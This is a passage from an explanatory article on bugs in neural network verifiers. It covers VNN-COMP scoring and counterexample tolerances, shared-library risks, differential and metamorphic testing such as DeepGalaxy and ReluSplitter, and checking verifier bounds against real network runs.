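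Writing the property is also error-prone. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0. The user also has to turn the requirement into a description of its violation by hand. Suppose the correct label's score, y₀, must be higher than both y₁ and y₂. The violation is

y₀ ≤ y₁ or y₀ ≤ y₂

If the user writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier will search only for inputs on which both wrong labels score at least as high as the right one. Scores of y₀ = 3, y₁ = 4 and y₂ = 1 would not count as a violation, although the network chooses the wrong label. A verifier with no bugs could therefore return UNSAT even when such an input exists.

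Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let users state such requirements more directly. CAISAR translates one specification for many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers, but it checks details such as the dimensions of the input before verification starts, and it can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it.

This argument explains misread properties and faulty imports well. It explains the pooling bug and the faulty "or" less well, because the developers presumably knew what a stride and an "or" mean and made a mistake in the code. A precise definition wouldn't have prevented those mistakes on its own, but the developers could have checked their code against it.

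### Are neural network verifiers unusual?

Other verification tools have plenty of bugs too, even SMT solvers, which are older and much more widely used. Researchers have found many of these bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many randomly generated inputs. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers* (Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues) summarises talks from a 2025 seminar that covered four of the campaigns below. Donaldson's article describes the one that used Csmith, a generator of random C programs.

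| Campaign | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| DIVER | The SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and dReal | 25 new bugs |
| Sherlock | Eight mature analyzers for C and C++ programs | 24 issues, of which 16 concerned soundness |
| Minotaur | 11 well-known program analyzers | 30 soundness and precision issues |
| Csmith | Frama-C, an analyzer for C programs | 50 bugs |
| Equifuzz | Commercial tools that compare hardware designs with software | 7 false proofs of equivalence and 5 failures to prove a true one |

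Some of the bugs DIVER found were logical errors that had been in released solvers for years. Chengyu Zhang, another speaker at the seminar, said that three methods for checking the answers of such tools had together uncovered thousands of bugs in SMT solvers, program verifiers and similar software.

Neural network verifiers are therefore not unusual in having bugs, or even in giving false proofs. It is much harder to say whether they have more bugs than SMT solvers. The campaigns counted distinct bugs that researchers found by trying to break the tools, whereas the competition counts wrong answers, and one bug can cause hundreds of wrong answers. Donaldson also points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends partly on how much fuzzing people have already done. A high count may just mean that nobody had looked for bugs before, and a weak fuzzer can produce a low count even if the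 tool is unreliable.

Some evidence suggests that sustained testing helps. Nauta and colleagues fuzzed several verifiers for ordinary programs, looking only for crashes. They found several bugs in VerCors, including a parsing error that affected only names consisting entirely of the letters u and l, and three in VeriFast, two of them new. They found none in Dafny, and suggest that this may be because other researchers had already built dedicated testing tools for it. Neural network verifiers have had less time to benefit from such work.

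Developers could in principle rule out soundness bugs by proving the verifier correct. In *Testing Dafny* (2022), Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues considered this far too much work, since experts had spent decades verifying a single set of tools. Donaldson thinks that AI models have recently made formal proofs much more practical, and that such projects may soon become common.

### Vibecheck

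If complexity, haste and small teams lead to bugs, vibecheck should have had many. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines many techniques, and they entered it in every benchmark. They call its branch-and-bound solver "maybe new", apparently because they weren't sure whether anyone had used the method before.

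Vibecheck came second in the 2026 regular track with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It had no incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN had one.

The developers' experience must have helped. Bak had already helped run the competition and developed nnenum, so he knew the subject and its common mistakes. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because Bak, Wehbe and a third colleague also entered nnenum in 2026, and it had 58 incorrect results.

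Vibecheck's developers also had thousands of queries from earlier competitions, along with other tools' answers, which were not available when the first verifiers were built. An AI assistant can repeatedly run a new program on these queries and correct it whenever its answers differ from those of the other tools. The competition results do not show how much such testing contributed to vibecheck's reliability.

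The clean record of vibecheck is strong evidence that a small team can build a complicated verifier quickly without introducing many obvious bugs, but it does not prove that vibecheck is sound. The tool received credit for 1,947 UNSAT answers, and on most benchmarks the organisers could have detected a false one only if another tool had found a counterexample. If vibecheck's developers corrected it by comparing it with other verifiers, it could also contain errors that those verifiers share. Donaldson thinks that AI has made prototypes much cheaper to build, but that we don't yet know whether it will do the same for high-quality, lasting software.

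### How much do the bugs matter?

At the 2025 seminar, Donaldson presented the case against putting much effort into fuzzing verifiers, and John Regehr of the University of Utah presented the case for it. Donaldson's main argument, as Christakis and colleagues record it, was that a verifier bug seemed unlikely to cause serious harm. For that to happen, the user's own program must also have a bug, the verifier bug must hide it, tests and reviews must miss it, and it must then cause a serious failure. In 2026 Donaldson wrote that he was still not fully convinced that such bugs are very dangerous, though he enjoys looking for them.

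Regehr's side replied that one faulty verifier can affect many users and programs at once. The more developers rely on proofs instead of tests, the more damage a false proof can do. Nobody can predict which bugs will affect users, and the history of unreliable compilers suggests it is better to test such tools early than to assume they work.

The debate was about verifiers for ordinary software. Donaldson's argument is weaker for neural networks because networks violate their requirements so often. Suppose a verifier wrongly proves one in a thousand false properties. If 1% of the properties are false, it will give one false proof per 100,000 queries. On SafeNLP, where the leading tools found 662 violations in 1,080 queries, the same verifier would give about 60 false proofs per 100,000 queries.

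But simple tests would catch many of those mistakes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to the bad region. It found 1,007 violations in the 2026 regular track, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182. Running the same attack alongside a faulty verifier would have a good chance of exposing a false UNSAT. The danger is greatest for violations the attack misses, which are also the main reason to use a verifier instead of an attack.

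Donaldson's side also argued that finding bugs is a poor use of effort if developers don't fix them. Developers of neural network verifiers dealt with the pooling bug and the faulty "or", but by the time Xie and Zhang's paper appeared, they had fixed only one of the five bugs it reported.

The false proofs by Reluplex, Marabou and MIPVerify all involved benchmarks or experimental networks, so they don't show that verifier bugs have harmed anyone. But the argument that harm is improbable depends on the conditions for harm coming together by chance. Someone who supplies a network can create those conditions deliberately, as Zombori and colleagues did when they built a backdoor that MIPVerify failed to detect.

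## Why is a disagreement between verifiers hard to settle and trace?

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on its counterexample, but an UNSAT answer covers every input in the region and usually comes with nothing to check. In the small network from earlier, one run on the point (1, −1) shows that y₁ can exceed 5, but no number of runs can show that y₁ never exceeds 6.5.

A counterexample is quick to check however long it took to find, but nobody knows an equally quick check that works for every UNSAT answer, and better programming would not change that. Some verifiers can write a proof certificate, a record of their reasoning that a separate program checks, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one in the competition as a long-term goal. Manino and colleagues decided not to rely on such records when they tested software verifiers, because checking them would have meant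 running other verifiers, which could also be wrong.

### What a pair of answers establishes

| One tool | The other tool | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, valid counterexample | UNSAT | The property is false, and the second tool is wrong |
| SAT, invalid counterexample | UNSAT | The first tool has a bug, but the property could be true or false |
| SAT, valid counterexample | Timeout | The property is false |
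| UNSAT | Timeout | Nothing contradicts or confirms the UNSAT answer |
| UNSAT | UNSAT | Nothing contradicts either answer, but both could be wrong |

Elsaleh and Katz settle a disagreement by running the network on the counterexample from the verifier that answered SAT. If the counterexample is invalid, they blame that verifier and use the other as the oracle verifier, whose answer they take as correct while debugging.

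An invalid counterexample from one tool doesn't prove that the other tool is correct, although that is a reasonable working assumption. Suppose the requirement is that y₁ stay at or below 5, and one tool returns SAT with the point (1, 1). The counterexample is invalid because the network outputs y₁ = 2 there. If a second tool returned UNSAT, it would still be wrong, because (1, −1) gives y₁ = 6.

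This nearly happened in the 2026 competition. Agate returned hundreds of invalid counterexamples on SafeNLP, apparently for properties that were false. If the only other entrant had wrongly claimed to prove those properties, the organisers would have penalised Agate and given the other tool full credit.

Verifiers often time out on the queries where a second verifier's answer would be most useful. Konstantin Kaulen built one of the 2026 benchmarks from six image classifiers. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it failed to settle 2,994. According to Ladner and colleagues, 18 of the benchmark's 60 queries come from those failures. If another tool answers UNSAT on one of the 18, α,β-CROWN, the contest's strongest verifier, is unlikely to contradict it.

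Benchmark designers also remove counterexamples on purpose. The α,β-CROWN team built the vision-transformer benchmark by discarding images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The remaining queries are hard, which makes them useful for comparing the tools' power. But the team warns, in a description that Kaulen and colleagues reprint, that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou reported proving every property in this benchmark in 2023, and ACT did the same in 2026.

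Even a correct UNSAT answer can rest on a faulty proof. Suppose a programmer leaves the "+ 1" out of the upper bound on z₁ but keeps it in the bound on z₂. The bound on y₁ becomes 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, which is at most 6. That is the true maximum, so the verifier is correct when it reports that y₁ stays at or below 6.5. It could not have proved this with the right formula. But the bound on z₁ is wrong, since it gives 1 at the point (1, 1), where z₁ is 2. Comparing verdicts on this property would not expose the mistake. Manino and colleagues say that some of the correct verdicts in their own tests may also have been "lucky guesses".

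### Counterexamples on the edge

Checking a counterexample is simple in principle, but many counterexamples are only barely valid. Violations often occur at the extremes of the allowed inputs, and many tools stop searching as soon as they find any violation, however small. Rounding can then move the input outside the allowed region or make the output satisfy the property. For example, the closest single-precision number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the property limits an input to at most 0.1 and the tool writes down the single-precision value, the counterexample lies just outside the allowed region.

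Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed a constraint by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the inputs changes the query itself. The small network gives an example:

- Both inputs must lie in [−1, 1], and the bad region is y₁ ≥ 6.0003. Since y₁ never exceeds 6, the correct answer is UNSAT.
- With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1.0001, −1.0001) becomes acceptable. There z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2.0002, so y₁ = 6.0006, and the answer is SAT.

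One verifier could prove the query as written while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version. The organisers could then count both answers as correct, or penalise the first verifier for a correct proof. The network here turned an input error of 0.0001 into an output error of 0.0006, and a deep network can magnify an input error far more.

Whether a counterexample counts can depend on a tiny tolerance. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the contest twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the violation.

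| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The more lenient check produced eight times as many incorrect results because it accepted more counterexamples, each of which could turn other tools' UNSAT answers from correct to incorrect. All 433 additional errors were UNSAT answers. SobolBox gave 382 of them, which is less surprising because its UNSAT answers are not proofs. The other 51 came from tools that normally prove their answers. For those, either a proof was wrong or the counterexample existed only because of rounding, and the published results don't show which.

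Each tool's number of credited SAT answers was the same in both scorings, so the tools that supplied the borderline counterexamples apparently kept their credit even under zero tolerance, when the opposite answers also counted as correct. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the only change in the ranking was a swap between fifth and sixth place.

Troxell and colleagues write that the 2025 competition used majority voting when tools disagreed because of numerical tolerances. But the rules in Kaulen and colleagues' report did not include voting. Under those rules, a valid counterexample decided the result, however many tools had answered UNSAT.

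### The 2026 validation rule

For 2026 the organisers wrote a stricter procedure, which Ladner and colleagues set out:

1. Check the submitted input against the property's input constraints, with no tolerance.
2. Run the network on that input with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) on an ordinary processor. Ignore any outputs that the tool listed.
3. Check the resulting outputs against the original output constraints, again with no tolerance. If they satisfy the constraints, the counterexample is correct. The tool gets its 10 points, and any tool that answered UNSAT gets the penalty.
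4. If the outputs miss the constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, put the counterexample in a separate class, "correct with tolerance". The tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise an UNSAT answer.

Any other counterexample counts as incorrect. In the example above, the point (1.0001, −1.0001) now fails the first step. The point (1, −1) passes it, but its output of 6 differs from 6.0003 by more than 10⁻⁴, so it fails too.

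Contradictory answers can still both earn points. If the bad region were y₁ ≥ 6.00005, the correct answer would still be UNSAT, but the point (1, −1) would miss the region by only 0.00005. A tool that answered SAT and returned that point would get full points, and so would a tool that answered UNSAT. The organisers accept this compromise because they don't want to penalise a tool for a small difference in rounding or treat such a weak counterexample as proof that another tool is wrong.

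The tolerance also matters more for some networks than for others. Suppose we divided the outputs of the small network by 100,000 and scaled the limit of 6.5 to match. The output y₁ would then range from 0 to 0.00006, and the bad region would begin at 0.000065. Every allowed input would produce an output within 10⁻⁴ of the bad region, so a tool could get full points for a false SAT by submitting any of them.

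Using the same software for every check makes the check easier to repeat, but ONNX Runtime still rounds numbers. The organisers also checked each tool's counterexamples on the type of machine its team had chosen, so counterexamples from different tools may have been checked on different processors. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline counterexample can still depend on such details.

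The stricter rule may explain many of the penalties on SafeNLP in 2026. nnenum had no incorrect results in either scoring of the 2025 contest, which also included SafeNLP, but it had 54 on that benchmark in 2026. NeuralSAT had at most 17 incorrect results in the whole regular track in 2025 but 86 on SafeNLP alone in 2026, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. Its credited SAT answers also fell from 1,055 to 998, even though the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

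Both tools may have found real violations but returned inputs very slightly outside the allowed region. If so, their verdicts were right, and rounding each input back inside its limits may fix the problem. The organisers may also have changed the queries, or the listed version of NeuralSAT may be out of date. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities from a set of false UNSATs.

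### Why agreement is weak evidence

If several verifiers answer UNSAT and none finds a counterexample, it is natural to trust that answer more than if it came from a single verifier. How much more depends on whether they could all be making the same mistake.

Suppose two verifiers each wrongly prove 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly prove the same property in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But if half of each verifier's errors come from a library they share, this will happen in about 1 of 200 cases, which is 50 times as often.

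α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple share auto_LiRPA. The developers of α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple mention the library in their competition entries. NeuralSAT's entry does not, so someone who used the competition report to choose a second verifier could easily pick one that shares its most important code with the first.

Settling disagreements by majority vote would have made the library's pooling bug more harmful, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have outvoted a third tool that had found a valid counterexample.

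Other entrants are related in less obvious ways. NNV and n2v come from one group, and so do nnenum and vibecheck. A team that misunderstands an operation may make the same mistake in both tools, even if it writes the second from scratch. Several otherwise separate tools also call Gurobi. The new standard parsers for VNN-LIB 2.0 should reduce disagreements about what a property means, but a mistake in one of them would affect every tool that uses it.

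Agreement between related tools still has some value. SuperSimple does not split queries into cases, so if it proves the same property as α,β-CROWN, a lost case can't be the only reason for α,β-CROWN's answer. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT is stronger evidence, because PyRAT's developers built it around zonotopes instead of auto_LiRPA's linear bounds. Agreement with Bright falls in between, because Bright uses many of the same published methods as α,β-CROWN, but its developers wrote their own version in a different framework. A mistake in the published mathematics could affect both tools, but a coding slip probably would not.

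### Finding the fault in the code

A valid counterexample can prove that a verifier's UNSAT result is wrong. The developer then knows that the verifier wrongly excluded that input at some point, but not which part of the code failed.

A developer can start by running the network on the counterexample, recording every neuron's value, and comparing these values with the verifier's bounds. ACT includes a check like this, comparing its bounds with what the network does on sampled inputs. The earlier bug, for example, drops the "+ 1" from the upper bounds on z₁ and z₂. At the counterexample (1, −1), the faulty upper bound on z₂ is 1, but z₂ is actually 2, so the error began in the first hidden layer.

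In a deep network, the first wrong bound may come dozens of layers before the output. Many of the later bounds will also be wrong, because the verifier computes them from earlier ones. A developer who works backwards from the false verdict may spend a long time studying correct code that was given wrong bounds.

Finding the first wrong bound may not reveal the cause, either. The swapped weight matrix from earlier would produce a wrong bound on the input to z₃, but so could a mistake in the code that bounds linear layers. To tell these apart, the developer also has to check whether the verifier loaded the right weights.

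Branch and bound makes the search for a fault much larger. Splitting on 20 neurons can create more than a million cases. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, storing a lower and an upper bound for every ReLU in every case would take over 600 million numbers. These bounds are rarely needed once the verifier has finished with a case, so the developer may have to change the program to record them and run it again.

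The developer then has to work out which case contained the counterexample and what happened to that case. The verifier may have closed it because of a faulty bound, or dropped it from the list without checking it. If it was dropped, every bound the verifier computed could be correct, in which case comparing bounds with neuron values would not reveal the bug.

Running the verifier again may not reproduce the error. On a graphics processor, rounding can change the last digits of a result from one run to the next. If two neurons are almost equally good candidates for splitting, that change can affect which one the verifier splits, leading it to search a different set of cases. The false proof may then disappear, although the bug is still there.

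Timing can have the same effect. Agate runs an attack and a proof search in parallel. If the proof search has a bug, Agate could return a false UNSAT when that search finishes first and a correct SAT when the attack does. Extra logging, or a slower but more predictable processor, could change which one finishes first, so trying to observe the bug could hide it.

When the verifier passes a case to an outside solver, the developer may see only the result "infeasible". If that result is wrong, the cause could be an incorrect constraint from the verifier, a misread status code, or a numerical error inside the solver. Users of a commercial solver such as Gurobi can't read its source code to find out which.

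A disagreement is easier to settle and trace on a small query, where a developer can check the bounds by hand and rerun the verifier in seconds. Elsaleh and Katz therefore shrink the network automatically before anyone looks for the bug.

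## How can bugs be found without knowing the right answer?

Tracing a bug requires a query that triggers it. The right answer to most queries is unknown, but a contradiction can still reveal a bug. Two verifiers may give conflicting answers to the same query, one verifier may give conflicting answers to related queries, or a verifier's bounds may exclude a value that the network actually computes.

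### Running several verifiers on generated queries

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree and checks whether their outputs differ. VNN-COMP does this on a fixed set of queries. DeepGalaxy, which Xie and Zhang built in 2022, generates new queries as it runs.

DeepGalaxy starts with one query about a small classifier of handwritten digits, which has three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The property to verify is that the label stays the same for every input within a distance of 0.1 from a given image. In each round, DeepGalaxy picks a query from its pool, changes it at random, and runs all the verifiers on the result. It reports a bug if they disagree. Otherwise, it adds the changed query to the pool, so later rounds can change it further.

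Five kinds of change apply to the network. The last column shows what each could do to the small network from earlier.

| Change | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Alters weights by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | z₃ = ReLU(0.7z₁ + 3.4z₂) |
| Weight shuffling | Shuffles the weights on one neuron's inputs | z₃ = ReLU(3z₁ + z₂) |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets the weights on one neuron's outputs to zero | z₃ = ReLU(z₁) |
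| Neuron activation inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's value before the activation function | z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| Neuron switch | Swaps two neurons in the same layer | z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |

The changed networks may be useless at recognising digits, but that doesn't matter, because the verifiers should still agree about them.

DeepGalaxy can also change the property by increasing or decreasing a constant by a random amount, removing a constant, or swapping two constants. For example, it might raise the distance from 0.1 to 0.15. Such changes are useful because many bugs cause wrong answers only for certain limits. The earlier verifier that left out the "+ 1" in its upper bounds correctly answers UNSAT when the limit on y₁ is 6.5. If DeepGalaxy lowers the limit to 5, the verifier still answers UNSAT, but another verifier can now contradict it with the point (1, −1).

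DeepGalaxy can pick the next query at random, pick the newest one, or switch randomly between these two rules. Picking the newest adds each change to the earlier ones, while a random choice returns to older queries. Xie and Zhang hope that the new queries will run parts of the verifiers' code that earlier queries did not, but none of the rules measures which code a query runs. Xie and Zhang also don't compare the rules or report which changes exposed the bugs.

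They tested Marabou, ERAN and Neurify, and a round took 39.6 seconds on average. They found the five bugs mentioned earlier: two in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. When the paper appeared, only ERAN's developers had confirmed their bugs, and they had fixed one of the two.

The two confirmed bugs show that the method can work. The other three are less certain, because DeepGalaxy reports a bug in whichever verifier disagrees with all the others. ERAN is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true property without having a bug. Xie and Zhang don't explain how they treated such answers, though they did inspect the bugs by hand before reporting them. Elsaleh and Katz run the network on the disputed counterexample, which is a more reliable way to decide which verifier is wrong.

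Differential testing misses errors that all the verifiers share, for example through a common library. It also misses a false UNSAT if every other verifier times out, and it can't test a feature that only one verifier supports. DeepGalaxy's changes also never add a layer or a new type of operation, so it could not have found the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA by starting from a fully connected network. Xie and Zhang planned to try larger starting networks and to vary the verifiers' settings. Varying the settings could expose bugs in optional passes, like the faulty "or".

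### Giving one verifier related queries

A tester can also use metamorphic testing, which means changing a query in a way that has a predictable effect on the answer, even if the answer is unknown. This needs only one verifier, so it can test features that no other tool supports.

| Change to the query | If the original answer is UNSAT | If the original answer is SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network with an equivalent one | UNSAT | SAT |
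| Reorder the alternatives in an "or" | UNSAT | SAT |
| Shrink the input region | UNSAT | Either |
| Enlarge the input region | Either | SAT |
| Cut the input region in two | UNSAT for both parts | SAT for at least one part |

If the verifier's answers break one of these rules, at least one answer is wrong. A timeout or an "unknown" doesn't break any of them.

Reordering the wrong labels could have exposed the faulty "or", because that bug made the verdict depend on their order. A tester could have noticed the verdict change without knowing which verdict was correct.

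Shrinking the input region helps expose bugs because verifiers often need fewer approximations on a small region. For example, the verifier that leaves out the constant in its upper bounds returns UNSAT on the full region for the requirement y₁ ≤ 5. When x₁ is restricted to [0.9, 1] and x₂ to [−1, −0.9], x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the verifier can calculate z₂ exactly, and its upper bound on y₁ rises to 6. It can no longer prove the requirement. If it then tests the centre of the smaller region, (0.95, −0.95), it gets y₁ = 5.7 and returns SAT. That point also lies in the full region, so the first answer was wrong.

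Replacing the network with an equivalent one can expose errors in how a verifier handles a particular operation. Average pooling, for example, is the same as a convolution whose weights are all equal. If a tester rewrote a pooling layer as a convolution, a verifier with auto_LiRPA's pooling bug would use different code and could find a violation it had missed.

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that automatically builds equivalent networks to make old benchmarks harder to verify. A ReLU is stable if its input never changes sign within the input region. Stable ReLUs are easy for a verifier because each acts as a linear function and needs no approximation or splitting. ReluSplitter turns stable neurons into unstable ones while keeping the network's output the same for every input.

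An identity shows how this is possible. For any numbers v and τ,

v = ReLU(v − τ) − ReLU(τ − v) + τ

In the small network, let v be z₁ + 3z₂, the input to z₃. Since v is never negative, z₃ is stable. Setting τ = 3 and replacing v with the right-hand side adds two ReLUs, with inputs v − 3 and 3 − v. Each input can be positive or negative, so both new ReLUs are unstable.

The rewritten network is harder to verify. In the original, one split on z₁ was enough to prove that y₁ stays at or below 6.5, because v was at most 6 in both cases. Suppose the verifier approximates the new ReLUs using the interval [0, 8] for v. Its upper bound on ReLU(v − 3) is then 5v/8, and its lower bound on ReLU(3 − v) is 0. After the same split, its upper bound on y₁ is

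5 × 6/8 + 3 = 6.75

This is above 6.5, so the verifier has to split again.

The 2025 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it took queries from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and used both the original and the rewritten networks. The properties stayed the same, but the rewritten versions had three times the time limit. Each pair of queries can serve as a metamorphic test, because a counterexample found on the easier original also refutes any UNSAT answer on the harder version.

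ReluSplitter does not seem to have exposed any bugs. Li and Nguyen say it is valuable for assessing whether verifiers are correct, but the result they highlight is that it makes benchmarks harder. The 2026 competition had a ReluSplitter benchmark, and only Agate received a regular-track penalty on it.

That is only weak evidence that the tools handle these networks correctly, because the competition scores every query separately. If several tools find a counterexample to an original query but none finds one to the rewritten version, a tool that answers UNSAT on the rewritten version gets full credit, even though the counterexample to the original proves it wrong. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using answers known in advance, which could catch such errors.

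Metamorphic testing misses bugs that affect both queries in the same way. If the parser always skips the first failure condition in a file, replacing the network won't reveal the mistake, though reordering the conditions might. The choice of changes also matters, since ReluSplitter's rewriting tests how a verifier handles ReLUs but not pooling. The two networks are also exactly equivalent only in real arithmetic. Subtracting 3 and adding it back can introduce rounding errors, so when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin, a conflict may come from rounding rather than a bug.

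### Comparing the bounds with real runs

A developer who has a counterexample can trace a false UNSAT by comparing each neuron's value with the verifier's bounds. The same comparison can find bugs when no counterexample is known, because correct bounds hold for every allowed input. The tester runs the network on sampled inputs and looks for values outside the bounds. One such value proves that something is wrong, and the tester doesn't need a second verifier or the answer to the query.

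ACT's developers write in their entry in the 2026 competition report that ACT compares sampled runs with its bounds to detect unsoundness in verifier implementations. They cite *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026), by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, where "concrete" refers to the values from real runs and "abstract" to the verifier's bounds.

For example, the comparison locates the earlier import mistake, which swapped the rows and columns of the small network's second weight matrix. The table lists the original network's values at the point (0.5, −0.5) beside the bounds that the verifier computes after the mistake.

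| Neuron | Value in the original network | Verifier's bounds | Within bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | [0, 2] | Yes |
| z₂ | 1 | [0, 2] | Yes |
| z₃ | 3 | [0, 2] | No |
| z₄ | 2 | [0, 10] | Yes |
| y₁ | 3 | [0, 2] | No |
| y₂ | −8 | [−14, 0] | Yes |

The first value outside its bounds is in the second hidden layer, where the mistake is. The bounds on y₁ are wrong only because the verifier computes them from the bounds on z₃.

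This point isn't a counterexample to the requirement that y₁ stay at or below 5, since y₁ is only 3 there. About 28% of the allowed inputs make z₃ exceed 2, but fewer than 2% are counterexamples, so the mistake is much easier to expose by checking bounds than by looking for a counterexample.

Running the verifier's own copy of the network at the same point can show whether the importer or the bounding code is at fault. The copy has the swapped weights, and its z₃ is 0, which is within the bounds. The verifier has therefore correctly bounded the wrong network, and the fault is in the importer. If the copy's value had also been outside the bounds, the bounding code would have been wrong. The tester still needs to run the original file in a separate program such as ONNX Runtime, because a check that uses only the verifier's copy would miss every import error.

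The first layer with a value outside its bounds isn't always the faulty one, because an earlier layer may have wrong bounds that the sampled inputs don't reveal. The tester can narrow the search by checking each bounding rule separately. For example, the ReLU line without its offset fails when a sample gives x = 3.

The comparison is more complicated with branch and bound because the bounds for each case only have to hold for inputs in that case, so the tester has to track which inputs belong to which case.

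### Which inputs to sample

Random inputs expose some wrong bounds immediately and others almost never. Suppose a bug makes the verifier cut the range of each input variable by 3%. A random input to an ACAS Xu network, which has five input variables, then has a 14% chance of falling outside the shrunken region. A random 784-pixel image will almost certainly have at least one pixel outside its shrunken range.

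Wrong bounds on hidden neurons can be much harder to expose. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 independent inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its value can reach 784, but on random inputs the positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only about 16. If the verifier's upper bound were 392, half the correct value, the sum would have to land about 24 standard deviations above its average to expose the error, which will never happen in practice with random inputs. Setting every input to 1 exposes the error in a single run.

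The tester should therefore look for inputs that push each neuron towards its limits. This is easy in the first layer, because the signs of the weights show which end of each input's range to use. For deeper layers, the tester can adjust the input step by step, as a standard attack does, but to raise or lower a hidden neuron's value instead of changing the output.

ACT also has a fuzzer that could supply many of the inputs. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes how the fuzzer changes a whole batch of inputs at once, keeps them inside the allowed region, and records the activations in each layer. The fuzzer can also scale each change to the range that the property allows for that input. In tests on six image classifiers with more than 400 properties, it processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a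 fuzzer that handled one input at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time.

Zhang and Sui built the fuzzer to test networks, but it could also help test verifiers. If it finds a violation of a property that a verifier has proved, the proof is wrong. The fuzzer would need some changes to check bounds. For convolutional layers, it keeps only the largest absolute activation in each channel, but checking bounds requires every neuron's value. It also favours inputs that activate new neurons or violate the property, which don't necessarily push a neuron close to its bounds.

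Another option is to use a solver instead of sampling. *ConstraintFlow* does this for bounding rules written in its own language, and usually finds a planted bug in a simple operation in less than a second. But it checks the rule as written in that language, so it would miss a coding mistake in an existing verifier.

Rounding can also push a value slightly outside correct bounds, so the tester should consider how far outside it is. In an ordinary single-precision network, an excess of 10⁻⁷ may be only rounding, while an excess of 1 almost certainly means the code is wrong. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a related idea to generate bounding rules automatically, scoring an unsound rule by how far it is from being sound.

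### Bugs that correct bounds don't prevent

A verifier can compute correct bounds and still give a wrong answer. It may misread the property, combine the alternatives in an "or" incorrectly, misinterpret an outside solver's result, or drop a case without checking it. Comparing bounds with sampled values does not detect any of these errors. A tester could catch some dropped cases by also checking that every sampled input belongs to at least one case the verifier finished.

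The check also can't catch mistakes in writing counterexamples, and ACT's own 2026 results probably include incorrect counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report three penalties for ACT on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The three best tools there settled all 186 queries and found 47 violated properties. ACT received credit for 46 violations, so it could have missed only one. At least two of its penalties were therefore probably for reporting violations of properties that hold.

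## How do test problems with known answers expose bugs?

If a tester knows the right answer to a problem in advance, one wrong answer from one verifier is enough to expose a bug. Comparing verifiers' answers exposes a bug only if two of them conflict. Known answers can therefore reveal errors that several tools share, and errors on queries where every other tool times out.

Bunel and colleagues' TwinStream networks, from 2017, have known answers, as do most of the programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. A tester can also get some known answers easily by running an attack. The α,β-CROWN team kept queries with known counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark to reveal unsound results. Such queries make up about 18% of the benchmark, according to the team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reprint. They are a weak test because many verifiers run their own attack before trying to prove anything.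 That attack will probably find the same counterexample, and the verifier will answer SAT without running the code that might contain the bug.

A better test uses a false property whose counterexample is very hard to find, or a true property that is hard to prove.

### Boolean formulas written as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark of 100 queries, from random Boolean formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Kaulen and colleagues report that the formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and that 50 are satisfiable and 50 are not. Ordinary SAT solvers solve random formulas of this size almost instantly, so the right answers are easy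 to obtain.

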